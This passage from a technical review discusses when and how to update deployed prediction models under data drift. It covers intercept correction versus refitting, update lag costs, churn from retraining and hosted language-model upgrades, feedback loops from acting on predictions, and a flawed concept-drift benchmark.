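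Leest and colleagues also followed the subscription model for twelve weeks, with five artificial faults. Labels arrived after 37 days. In week 6 a join failed for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little, and correcting a faulty list of payment methods would have helped more. In week 9 the most valuable repair was to correct the currency units. The full method identified this repair, but the same test without reweighting predicted that it would make the model slightly worse. In week 12 replacing out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have missed more cancellations.

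The method can miss a large drop in the model's performance, as it did in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. Like other methods that use no current labels, it can't reproduce a new rule about slow leaks. If hand checks show an error rate clearly above the estimate, the team should look for a change of that kind. Identifying the fault may be the hardest part in practice, but the experiments used simulated faults and assumed that engineers had identified them correctly.

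### How much of the model to change

Once the team has ruled out a fault, it has to decide how much of the model to change. Clinical researchers have studied this choice mostly with logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of p features:

Z₀ = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

They compare three updates of increasing size.

| Update | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
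|---|---|---|
| Correct the intercept | a_new + Z₀ | 1 |
| Correct the intercept and slope | a_new + s × Z₀ | 2 |
| Refit the whole model | New a and new b₁ … bₚ | p + 1 |

Correcting the intercept raises or lowers every prediction, for example to match a changed base rate. Adjusting the slope s makes predictions more or less extreme. Refitting can change each feature's influence separately.

A smaller change needs fewer cases because every estimated number adds error. In large samples, estimating k numbers from n cases raises the expected log loss on new cases by about k/(2n). Log loss penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. With 500 labels, correcting only the intercept adds about 0.001. Refitting the intercept and 40 feature coefficients adds about 0.041, and the insurer would need 20,500 labels, or 41 weeks of hand checks, to bring that down to 0.001. Refitting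 is worthwhile only if errors in the old coefficients now raise the log loss by more than refitting would.

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured the difference using US school surveys. They built a score on the 2015 survey and applied it to four later ones. Its AUROC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four surveys. With 250 new labels, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and correcting the intercept worked better in all 50 repetitions. The intercept correction met the researchers' standard for good calibration in 76–88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels and in 92–100% with 2,000.

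Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, proposed a way to let the data decide. It uses likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether a more flexible model fits the new cases better than chance would explain:

1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If it doesn't fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept correction. If it doesn't fit significantly better, correct only the intercept.
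3. Otherwise, compare it with the correction of both intercept and slope. If it doesn't fit significantly better, correct those two numbers. If it does, refit.

Testing each update separately against the original model would lead to unnecessary changes more often. Testing the updates in a fixed order keeps the probability of an unnecessary change close to the chosen 5%, although it reached 7–8% in simulations with few cases.

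In one example, a model predicted which prostate cancers were indolent, meaning they posed little danger. These made up 20% of cancers in the original data but 49% in a new group of 278 men found through screening. The refitted model fitted far better than the original (p < 0.001) but not significantly better than the intercept correction (p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the intercept correction. Refitting would have made the predictions too extreme. In a second example, with 822 brain-injury patients, the procedure selected refitting, but this raised the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.85. Davis and colleagues warn that a statistically significant improvement may make no practical difference to patients.

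Closed testing did less well when Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used it repeatedly in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. Every quarter for six years, they updated a model that predicts death in the first year after a lung transplant, each time using only the latest quarter's patients.

| Strategy | Updates | AUC | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
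| Never update | 0 | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Correct the intercept | 24 | 0.605 | 0.113 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.575 | 0.116 |
| Refit | 24 | 0.570 | 0.118 |

Five of the 12 updates selected by closed testing were full refits, which estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. With two years of data per update, closed testing and refitting performed nearly as well as the intercept correction but never better. Correcting the intercept seems the safer default when recent cases are scarce and nothing suggests that individual features have changed their meaning. Closed testing becomes more useful as cases accumulate.

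### A rule for recalibrating or retraining

*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* proposes a rule that recalibrates after moderate shifts and retrains after severe ones. The rule uses a drift score, the calibration error, and the AUC. The drift score gives equal weight to the average KS distance of the numerical features and a similar measure for the categorical ones. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies.

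| Drift score | Action |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.03 | None |
| About 0.03 to 0.05 | Recalibrate if the calibration error is at least 0.094 |
| Above about 0.05 | Retrain, and also recalibrate if the calibration error is at least 0.094 or the AUC is at most 0.566 |

The researchers tested the rule on a dataset of 1.35 million loans, predicting defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that retraining costs five times as much as recalibration. In the next table, instability is the sum of the average yearly changes in AUC and calibration error.

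| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Drift-based rule | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The rule triggered one retraining and two recalibrations. These account for only 7 of the 12 units of cost, so the total probably includes the initial training. The rule achieved about 60% of yearly retraining's improvement in AUC at about a quarter of the cost. Recalibrating every year reduced the average calibration error but made it less stable, perhaps because each correction also fitted some of the previous year's noise.

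A medical example also suggests that a few well-chosen updates can help a lot. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, researchers who monitored a model of kidney injury for six years retrained it once and recalibrated it twice. The updated model stayed better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

The evidence that the loan rule makes performance more stable is weak. The rule's advantage over yearly retraining is tiny, the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers chose the drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested the rule. They also assumed that a lender would know each year's defaults in time to update the model for the next year, which is unrealistic.

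A more basic problem is that the retraining rule checks for drift first. It would not trigger any action after the new rule on slow leaks, however many wrong decisions the hand checks found. It would also trigger retraining after a large but harmless shift, even if calibration was good and the AUC hadn't changed. It would be safer to act on a confirmed loss of performance, whatever the drift score.

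## What a late update costs

From the start of a harmful shift until a repair takes effect, the insurer makes extra wrong decisions every week. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, call the time between a change in the data and the response to it "data-action latency". The loss that builds up over this time is

loss = extra error rate × decisions per week × weeks of lag × cost per error

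Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 13%, a wrong decision costs $20 on average, and ten weeks pass before an updated model takes over. The insurer then makes 0.03 × 100,000 × 10 = 30,000 extra wrong decisions, which cost $600,000.

That sum counts the whole rise in errors as a result of the delay, which is right only if the update restores the old error rate. A retrained model would still be wrong on 12% of the harder winter claims, so an instant update would have prevented only 10,000 of the 30,000 errors, and the delay cost $200,000.

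### Where the weeks go

The detection delay defined earlier includes the wait for labels, but the table lists that wait separately because it needs a different remedy. The table compares the insurer, whose staff check claims within a week, with an otherwise identical firm that learns the right decisions only after six months. Both get 500 labels a week and use a CUSUM rule like the earlier one, which needs about three weeks of labels to detect a rise to 13%. The other durations are assumptions.

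| Part of the lag | Labels after one week | Labels after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for labels | 1 week | 26 weeks |
| Gathering enough evidence for an alarm | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Finding the cause | 1 week | 1 week |
| Rebuilding and testing the model | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Approval and release | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 35 weeks |
| Extra wrong decisions | 30,000 | 105,000 |
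| Cost | $600,000 | $2.1 million |

The insurer spends as long on approval as on gathering the evidence for an alarm, so a better alarm rule could save no more time than a quicker approval committee. The other firm spends three quarters of its lag waiting for labels, so it would save 25 of its 35 weeks by checking a small random sample by hand, as the insurer does. If it instead received 100,000 labels a week and could raise the alarm after one week of them, it would save only two weeks.

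Late labels also mean that the new model is trained on older data. The firm starts rebuilding in week 30, when it has labels only for claims from the first four weeks after the shift. By the time it releases the model in week 35, even the newest claims in the training data are 31 weeks old. If the data have continued to change since then, the new model is already out of date at release.

Jenkins and colleagues point out a similar effect of long training periods. If an outcome becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five years matches the middle of the period rather than the end. For a model retrained on a schedule, the average age of its training data while in use is therefore

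average age = w/2 + d + T/2

where w is the length of the training period, d is the time from the newest training case to release, and T is the time between updates.

Suppose the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every week that the labels age, and each model is trained on eight weeks of labels. The insurer releases each model six weeks after the newest claim in its training data. Retraining every four weeks instead of every twelve lowers the average age of the labels from 16 weeks to 12, and the extra error rate from 1.6 points to 1.2. For the other firm, the same change lowers the average age from 41 weeks to 37. This also prevents 400 errors a week, but 3,700 extra errors a week remain because the labels are still old.

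A temporary measure can reduce the loss before the new model is ready. If the new rule on slow leaks is the cause, the insurer could send those claims to examiners as soon as it finds this out, in week 5. That would halve the loss if the examiners can handle 3,000 more claims a week.

### A national health-risk model

The harm from a late update also depends on how fast the model gets worse. One of the largest studies of this decline concerns Care Assessment Needs (CAN), a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate patients' risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. CAN ranks more than five million veterans by risk, and several offices treat the top 10% as high-risk.

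Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied version 2.5, a logistic regression fitted to 2016 data. The agency began using it only in January 2019. They applied the original coefficients to veterans' records from each December between 2016 and 2020, and compared the scores with outcomes measured the following March. This gave 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. The percentages in the table come from their counts.

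| Scores from December | Veterans who had the outcome | Flagged veterans who had it | Share of all outcomes that CAN flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2017 | 3.9% | 18.7% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

No measure of performance changed significantly between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Over the whole period, precision (the share of flagged veterans who had the outcome) fell by four percentage points. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant about 18,300 more false positives. Between the 2019 and 2020 scores, which they treat as the pandemic period, precision fell by 1.4 points and false positives rose by about 7,100.

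The largest yearly fall, 2.7 points, came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and none of the study's three periods isolates it. The outcomes for the 2019 scores ran only until March 2020, so most of them came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The pandemic therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

A faster update might not have prevented much of it either. CAN always flags about 10% of veterans, so when fewer veterans go into hospital or die, a smaller share of those it flags will do so. The veterans it flagged accounted for 48% of all outcomes at both the start and the end. With that share unchanged, the drop in outcomes alone would have lowered precision to 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues observed. Recalibration would not have changed the ranking, so the model would have flagged the same people. Retraining could have helped only by ranking veterans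 better than the original model did.

The fall in precision still affected how the agency used the scores. Some of its offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, but among the high-risk veterans who had a visit, the proportion who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

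### Slow and fast decay

EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, got worse over a much longer time. Its developers built it in 1999 from the records of 14,781 patients in eight European countries, according to *Risk Stratification for Postoperative Mortality in Cardiac Surgery*. Surgery then became safer. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives figures from 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died in hospital and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6%, about a third too high. By the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate.

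The predictions rose because patients' recorded risk factors got worse, even as their chances of survival improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* found the same pattern in UK patients aged 70 to 79 between 2002 and 2016. Their average predicted risk rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while actual mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

Such an error could make a poor hospital look good. At the end of the 2001–2011 period, a hospital's 5% death rate would have been well below the average prediction of 7.6% but almost twice the actual average. The replacement, EuroSCORE II, appeared in 2012, 13 years after the original. Dividing every patient's predicted odds of death by about three, a form of intercept correction, would have removed most of the average error in 2011.

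Models for COVID-19 patients became inaccurate much sooner. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, followed a model that predicted 28-day survival in a New York hospital group. The average gap between predicted and observed survival grew from 4.7 percentage points in the first test to 11.9 in later patients. Time may not account for the whole increase, because the first test covered only one hospital and the later one covered all 12. Recalibrating the model whenever the gap in the latest 2,000 patients exceeded three points cut the average gap to 1.6. Survival takes 28 days to observe, so a live version would always rely on data from patients admitted at least four weeks earlier.

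By contrast, *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* found little decline in performance over a decade in Hong Kong. A mortality model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUROC of 0.852 on patients from 2018, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017. But AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high while the predicted probabilities become badly wrong, as they did with EuroSCORE.

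### How often to update

The best evidence on when to update a model comes from replaying old data as if they were arriving for the first time. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, using five years of visits to a children's emergency department in Perth and comparing nine retraining intervals with a model that was never retrained. They added up patients' predicted chances of admission to forecast how many beds the hospital would need each day. The forecast was off by an average of 2.6 beds with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was not statistically significant.

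*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a related study of a mixed adult and children's hospital, found no significant difference between quarterly and half-yearly retraining. The average bed error was 4.5 with quarterly retraining and 4.0 with half-yearly retraining, compared with 7.4 without retraining. The error grew over the six years despite the updates. Each update used all the data since 2016, which may have diluted recent changes.

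The lung-transplant study by Schnellinger and colleagues helps separate the effect of the update interval from that of the amount of training data. Besides quarterly updates on the latest quarter's patients, it tested longer intervals and longer training windows. The table gives the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which adds up the gaps between predicted and observed deaths across groups of patients. Lower is better, and the model that was never updated scored 291.

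| Data in each update | Interval | Correct the intercept | Refit the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 1 quarter | 29 | 358 |
| 2 quarters | 1 quarter | 33 | 82 |
| 2 quarters | 2 quarters | 29 | 107 |
| 4 quarters | 1 quarter | 26 | 43 |
| 4 quarters | 4 quarters | 39 | 56 |
| 8 quarters | 1 quarter | 32 | 25 |
| 8 quarters | 8 quarters | 70 | 77 |

More frequent refitting worked better only when the amount of data stayed the same, although the paper concludes that more frequent updating worked better whatever the method. With two years of data, refitting every quarter scored 25 and refitting every two years scored 77, where lower is better. But refitting every quarter on that quarter's patients alone was the worst strategy, because a single quarter had too few deaths. An operator can update often and avoid this problem by keeping some older cases in the training data. Correcting the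 intercept worked well at every interval up to a year.

### Schedules compared with triggers

A trigger could in principle keep the lag short without updating when nothing has changed. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, using models that help run computer systems (AIOps). The models predicted which jobs would fail in Google's and Alibaba's data centres and which hard drives would fail at Backblaze, a storage company. They trained five types of model on the first half of each dataset and replayed the rest day by day for Google, week by week for Alibaba and month by month for Backblaze. They repeated every test 100 times.

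They tried three triggers. DDM fires when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far, STEPD when recent accuracy differs significantly from earlier accuracy, and PERM when the model does worse on data in their true order than on shuffled data. The next table averages the published results over the five types of model, leaving out Alibaba, where there were only three chances to update. The gain is the relative increase in AUC over a model that was never updated.

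| Strategy | Google: updates | Google: gain | Backblaze: updates | Backblaze: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 13 | 4.0% | 17 | 10.0% |
| STEPD | 10 | 3.9% | 12 | 9.7% |
| PERM | 6 | 2.8% | 3 | 5.2% |
| DDM | 3 | 2.2% | 5 | 9.2% |

Frequent updating mattered more on the Google data, where the failure rate jumped from day to day. There, DDM made a fifth as many updates as the schedule and achieved just over half its gain. On the Backblaze data, where the failure rate changed gradually, DDM achieved about nine tenths of the schedule's gain with about a quarter of the updates. STEPD nearly matched the schedule's gain on both datasets but still made about three quarters as many updates.

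Dasari limited each retraining rule to 5, 10 or 20 updates and got a less favourable result for triggers. After an abrupt shift halfway through the simulations, a model retrained at regular intervals was right on 70% of cases. Retraining when recent errors passed a threshold gave 62%, retraining on ADWIN's alarms gave 61%, and never retraining gave 49%. The threshold rule often used up its updates on noise before the shift, while ADWIN left many of its updates unused, especially when the shift was gradual. When the data switched back and forth between two states, the threshold rule did slightly better than retraining at regular intervals, but the difference was not significant.

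The two studies probably disagree because their triggers ran under different conditions. Lyu and colleagues had thousands of labelled cases in each period and no limit on updates, whereas Dasari's threshold rule estimated the error rate from 200 cases and could run out of updates. A firm with 500 labels a week is closer to Dasari's situation, so a regular schedule seems safer for it, with a trigger added for sudden large losses. More selective rules may do better. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) found that a cautious rule that learns from earlier decisions outperformed a schedule with the same number of updates, even with late labels.

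Triggered updates can also make a model worse. *Performance-based drift detection for active machine learning model adaption* (Derzsi, Stinner and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 35 heating and ventilation devices. Every combination of trigger and model improved predictions for heat exchangers, by 9% to 36%, but most made predictions for boilers worse. The original boiler models were already accurate and had been trained on a full year of data, while each update used only the data since the previous alarm.

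### What the replays leave out

Most of these studies assume that labels arrive immediately. Schnellinger and colleagues updated their model on patients who received transplants in early 2010 and tested it on those from the next quarter, but nobody could have known the one-year survival of the early patients until 2011. The delay matters much less for a data centre, where a job's outcome is known when it ends.

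They also tend to assume a new model can be used immediately. Dasari is an exception, and found that delays can make a schedule impossible to keep. When training and release took 520 steps and the schedule called for an update every 500, the system had to skip every other update. The insurer needs five weeks to rebuild and approve a model, so it can't retrain weekly unless it works on several versions at once. The Perth hospital's model takes about five minutes to retrain on powerful hardware, but approval and release could take far longer.

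Most of the work involved in each release is missing as well. Lyu and colleagues mention testing, integration, deployment and monitoring, but measure only computing time and the number of updates. They estimate that training with daily updates on the Google data cost $8,069, compared with $2,105 for DDM. But both figures multiply seconds of computing by an hourly price, and the correct amounts are about $2.24 and $0.58. Saving on computing is therefore little reason to update those models less often. Staff time and the risk of a bad release also count against an unnecessary update, and could easily matter more.

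Finally, a replay can't show how people would have responded to a different model. If doctors treat the patients a model flags and prevent some deaths, some of its correct warnings will look like false positives. A team can correct for the delays more easily by replaying its own records, training each model only on labels that were available at the time, and deploying it in the replay only after the usual weeks of rebuilding and approval.

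## What an unnecessary update costs

Suppose the insurer retrains its classifier although the error rate is still 10%. The computing may cost very little, but the new model can be less accurate than the old one, especially if it was trained on only a few recent claims or on records that the old model distorted. Even an equally accurate replacement will make mistakes on claims that the old model got right. Staff also have to test any replacement before release.

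### Learning from too few recent cases

A model trained only on recent cases is up to date but has less to learn from. The expected squared error of an estimate has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

An old model's bias is how far the truth has moved since training. Its variance comes from randomness in the training sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

Suppose claims fall into 40 equally common types, and the model only has to estimate the share of each type that needs review, which is about 20%. The old model learned from 20,000 labelled claims, or 500 of each type. A month of hand checks provides 2,000, or 50 of each type. An estimate from n claims has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 / n.

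In the table, the true share has since risen by the stated amount in half of the types and fallen by the same amount in the other half. Each entry is a model's typical error (the square root of its expected squared error) in percentage points.

| Change in the true share | Old model | Trained on last month only | Trained on old and recent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 points | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
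| 8 points | 8.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The old model outperforms the one trained on last month's claims until the shares have changed by more than five percentage points. After a three-point change, the team would need about ten weeks of hand checks before a model trained only on recent claims matched the old one. Training on old and recent claims together works best after a small change, but after a large one the old claims make the estimates worse.

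*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared such strategies on records from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes. The study's models predicted which weeks would have more than three long episodes of very high blood sugar. The researchers split each of four datasets into six periods, with different patients in each period. The ranges in the next table come from the study's four analyses, which grouped patients by sex, age, parents' education and family income.

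| Strategy | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.59–0.62 |
| Retrain on the latest period | 0.60–0.61 |
| Retrain on a random sample of all earlier periods, as large as one period | 0.64–0.65 |
| Retrain on all earlier periods | 0.64–0.65 |

The model that was never updated was also trained on a single period, so replacing its patients with more recent ones did not improve results. Training on the random sample worked better than training on the latest period, although the sample was no larger, so the number of records can't be the whole explanation. The variety of patients probably matters, because a period covered only about 17 to 30 patients on average and weekly records from the same patient tend to be alike. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that clinical models do need updates, and their results support this for updates that keep the older data.

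### Breaking what used to work

Two models with the same error rate can be wrong on different cases. Churn is the share of cases on which the old and the updated model give different predictions. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. As shares of all cases,

change in error rate = negative flips − positive flips

so the error rate alone doesn't reveal how many flips there are. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, illustrate this with an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, for which churn can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. At the insurer, the same improvement might change 1,000 decisions a week, all for the better. It might also change 19,000, of which 9,000 would go from right to wrong.

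Some negative flips occur even when the data and the design stay the same, because a neural network starts training from random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, trained programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. When they changed only the seed, at least 1.55% of words went from right to wrong, and these flips made up about a fifth of the new program's errors on words. At that rate, retraining the insurer's classifier for no reason would produce 1,550 newly wrong decisions a week, along with about as many corrections.

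Updates that improve accuracy also cause negative flips. In the same study, switching to a larger language model raised accuracy at interpreting requests to a virtual assistant from 85.7% to 87.0%. But 3.3% of the requests went from right to wrong, accounting for a quarter of the larger model's errors. Adding a quarter more training data to the smaller model raised its accuracy by 0.6 points and caused negative flips on 3.0% of requests.

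Flips may also affect some groups more than others. Bilionis and colleagues found frequent flips for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. The study had fewer than 500 patients, so that gap could easily be chance, but an insurer could check for a similar gap across its regions.

### Updates to hosted language models

A firm that uses a hosted language model often can't refuse an update for long, because vendors retire old versions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what such updates make worse. They asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 test questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and by more than chance would explain.

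Xu and Wu tested three possible upgrades on three benchmarks, for nine comparisons in all. In six of them, the average score rose, yet the upgraded model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. The rates may be lower in everyday use, because they chose benchmarks on which the models were often right on some attempts and wrong on others.

The repetition was necessary because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per model at random, 175 answers across the nine comparisons went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were on questions where performance had reliably worsened, and this method missed another 115 such questions.

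Some failures depend on how a firm uses a model's answers. On a test of following instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower under marking that allowed small differences in format. A human reader might not notice such differences, but they could cause a program that expects an exact format to fail.

A new model may also respond badly to instructions written for the old one. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had language models grade how well passages answered search queries, changing only the model and keeping the prompts fixed. On one set of queries, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% under one prompt, but raised it from 39% to 45% under another. A firm that changes models therefore has to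 test its prompts again and perhaps rewrite them.

The firm could prevent some flips by sending risky cases back to the old model, if it knew which cases were risky. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in six updates of openly available models and found none that always worked best. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often.

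Cai and colleagues' main finding, that a better average can hide many new errors, thus still holds for much stronger models. Their percentages don't carry over, because Cai and colleagues compared single answers from small models, whereas Xu and Wu counted only large, repeatable changes. A vendor's update also changes much more about a model than its random seed.

### When success misleads the next model

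Retraining can do more serious damage if people act on the predictions and change the outcomes. Suppose the insurer has a second model, which predicts burst pipes. It correctly gives 1,000 homes with old pipes a 30% risk for the coming winter. The insurer sends a plumber to every home with a risk above 20%, and the visits prevent two thirds of the bursts, so pipes burst in 100 of these homes instead of 300.

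The model now looks wrong because it predicted three times as many bursts as occurred. A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes would raise an alarm, and the team might retrain the model because it had worked. The new model learns that old pipes carry a 10% risk, so the insurer stops the visits and 300 pipes burst the next winter. If the team then retrains on that winter alone, the estimate returns to 30% and the cycle starts again.

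Liley and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this "naive updating". They show that repeating it can make a score swing between two values, as it does here, or settle at a point where it predicts its own effect. The score could settle if the insurer put more effort into homes with higher predicted risk. It might then end up somewhere between 10% and 30%, which would be neither the risk without a visit nor the risk with a full one.

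One of their remedies is a hold-out set, a group whose scores nobody acts on. If the insurer picked 100 of the 1,000 homes at random and skipped their visits, it would expect 20 more bursts but could estimate the untreated risk with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Skipping plumbers' visits may be acceptable, but withholding treatment from patients is much harder to justify.

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of the bias on CHARTwatch, a model used at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020 to warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. They examined 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often the alerts prevented deterioration, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulation, the bias lowered AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the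 losses added up over successive updates.

Colacci and colleagues also tried removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since the alert might have saved them, and concluded that this may help. Removing them can keep high-risk patients near the top of the ranking, which is all that AUC measures, but it distorts the probabilities. In the pipe example, it would remove the 900 visited homes that had no burst and leave only the 100 that did, so the next model would estimate the risk at 100%.

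### When errors become training data

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that retraining a model after successful interventions can lead it to underestimate risk, while retraining it on outcomes that its own false positives caused can lead it to overestimate risk.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from intensive care. A model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, so doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. The patient's record now matches the prediction, and the next model, trained on such records, learns to repeat the error. The model may even seem to improve when it is tested against those records.

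The share of false labels depends on how much old data the team keeps. If 90% of patients would survive and the model wrongly flags 20% of them, up to 18% of the new labels could be false. If the team also trains on an equal number of older, correct labels, that limit falls to 9%.

Adam and colleagues simulated this process on hospital records with yearly updates until 2019. They assumed the worst case, in which every patient the model wrongly flagged went on to die. When the first model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, large neural networks got worse much faster than logistic regression because they fitted the false labels more closely. When it wrongly flagged 10%, model size made no clear difference.

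In a similar simulation with income data, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the team kept all the old data, but they made the model significantly worse if the team trained only on a moving window of recent cases. So a short window both increases estimation error and gives more weight to the old model's mistakes.

The insurer could have the same problem if it trained on the outcomes of all 100,000 weekly claims. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong decisions each week are payments that an examiner would have stopped. Few customers complain about being paid, so the records list these payments as correct. A new model would learn to make them too, and the error rate would appear to be 4% instead of 10%. Random hand checks avoid this problem if the checkers decide each claim before seeing the classifier's answer.

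Cleaning the labels afterwards is difficult. On the hospital records, the best remedy Adam and colleagues tried was to drop every new case the model had flagged. On credit data, none of three methods for finding the false labels did better than chance. Their simulations probably overstate how quickly performance declines, because real doctors reject some predictions. But *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining on a model's own outputs can make the model more useful while strengthening its biases, so better average performance doesn't rule the problem out.

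### Review, revalidation and trust

Even an update that avoids all these problems takes work to release. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes how a Scottish team had to rebuild much of SPARRA version 4, a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions, before anyone could use it. The team had developed it in a secure computing environment and could not take the trained model out because it might have revealed patients' details. They reproduced the data processing elsewhere, retrained the model, and checked its ranking and calibration against the original. They also had to consider that family doctors could already see version 3's scores and might have prevented some admissions that would otherwise have appeared in version 4's training data.

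Each update takes the insurer five weeks of rebuilding, testing and approval, so monthly updates would take 60 weeks of work a year. More releases also mean more chances to approve a slightly worse model, and small losses can add up over several approvals.

The people who use a model also have to adjust to an update. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) argues that users learn which cases they can rely on a model for, and that negative flips undermine this knowledge. An examiner may have learned that the classifier is nearly always right about broken windows and stopped double-checking those claims. If an update makes the classifier worse on those claims, more of its mistakes will get through, even if it has improved overall.

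They see no harm in a change from one wrong answer to another. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, disagree, because users may have learned to work around the old mistakes. Their objection seems right when the mistakes are predictable. If the old classifier always misread one repair firm's invoices, examiners would know to check them, but they would not know to expect a new type of error. Both papers argue that this loss of trust occurs, but neither measures it, so a team should ask its own users how much trouble a change would cause.

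### Why constant updating wins on some benchmarks

Benchmarks often seem to show that models should update constantly. One of the most popular, the Electricity dataset, contains 45,312 half-hourly records from New South Wales, which models use to predict whether the price will go up or down. Researchers had used it in more than 40 experiments on changing data by early 2013, when Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out a problem with it in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*.

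The price goes down in 58% of the records, so a model that always predicts "down" is right 58% of the time. A rule that repeats the last answer is right 85% of the time, because ups and downs come in runs that last about seven records on average. If every record were independent, the rule would be right only when two unrelated answers happened to match:

0.58² + 0.42² = 51%

Žliobaitė then tested a change detector that raised alarms at random, whether or not the data had changed. After each alarm, a simple model discarded its past data and started again, predicting whichever answer had been more common since the alarm and using no other information. Its accuracy was 58% without alarms and rose as alarms became more frequent, reaching 85% with an alarm after every record. The alarms helped only because they made the model discard everything except the latest answers, which resembled the next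 one.

Žliobaitė collected 17 published results for this dataset, and 11 were below the 85.3% achieved by repeating the last answer. Bifet (2017), in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress*, also found that a method that detects no changes can improve a classifier's accuracy. He advises against judging detectors only by the accuracy of the classifiers they update.

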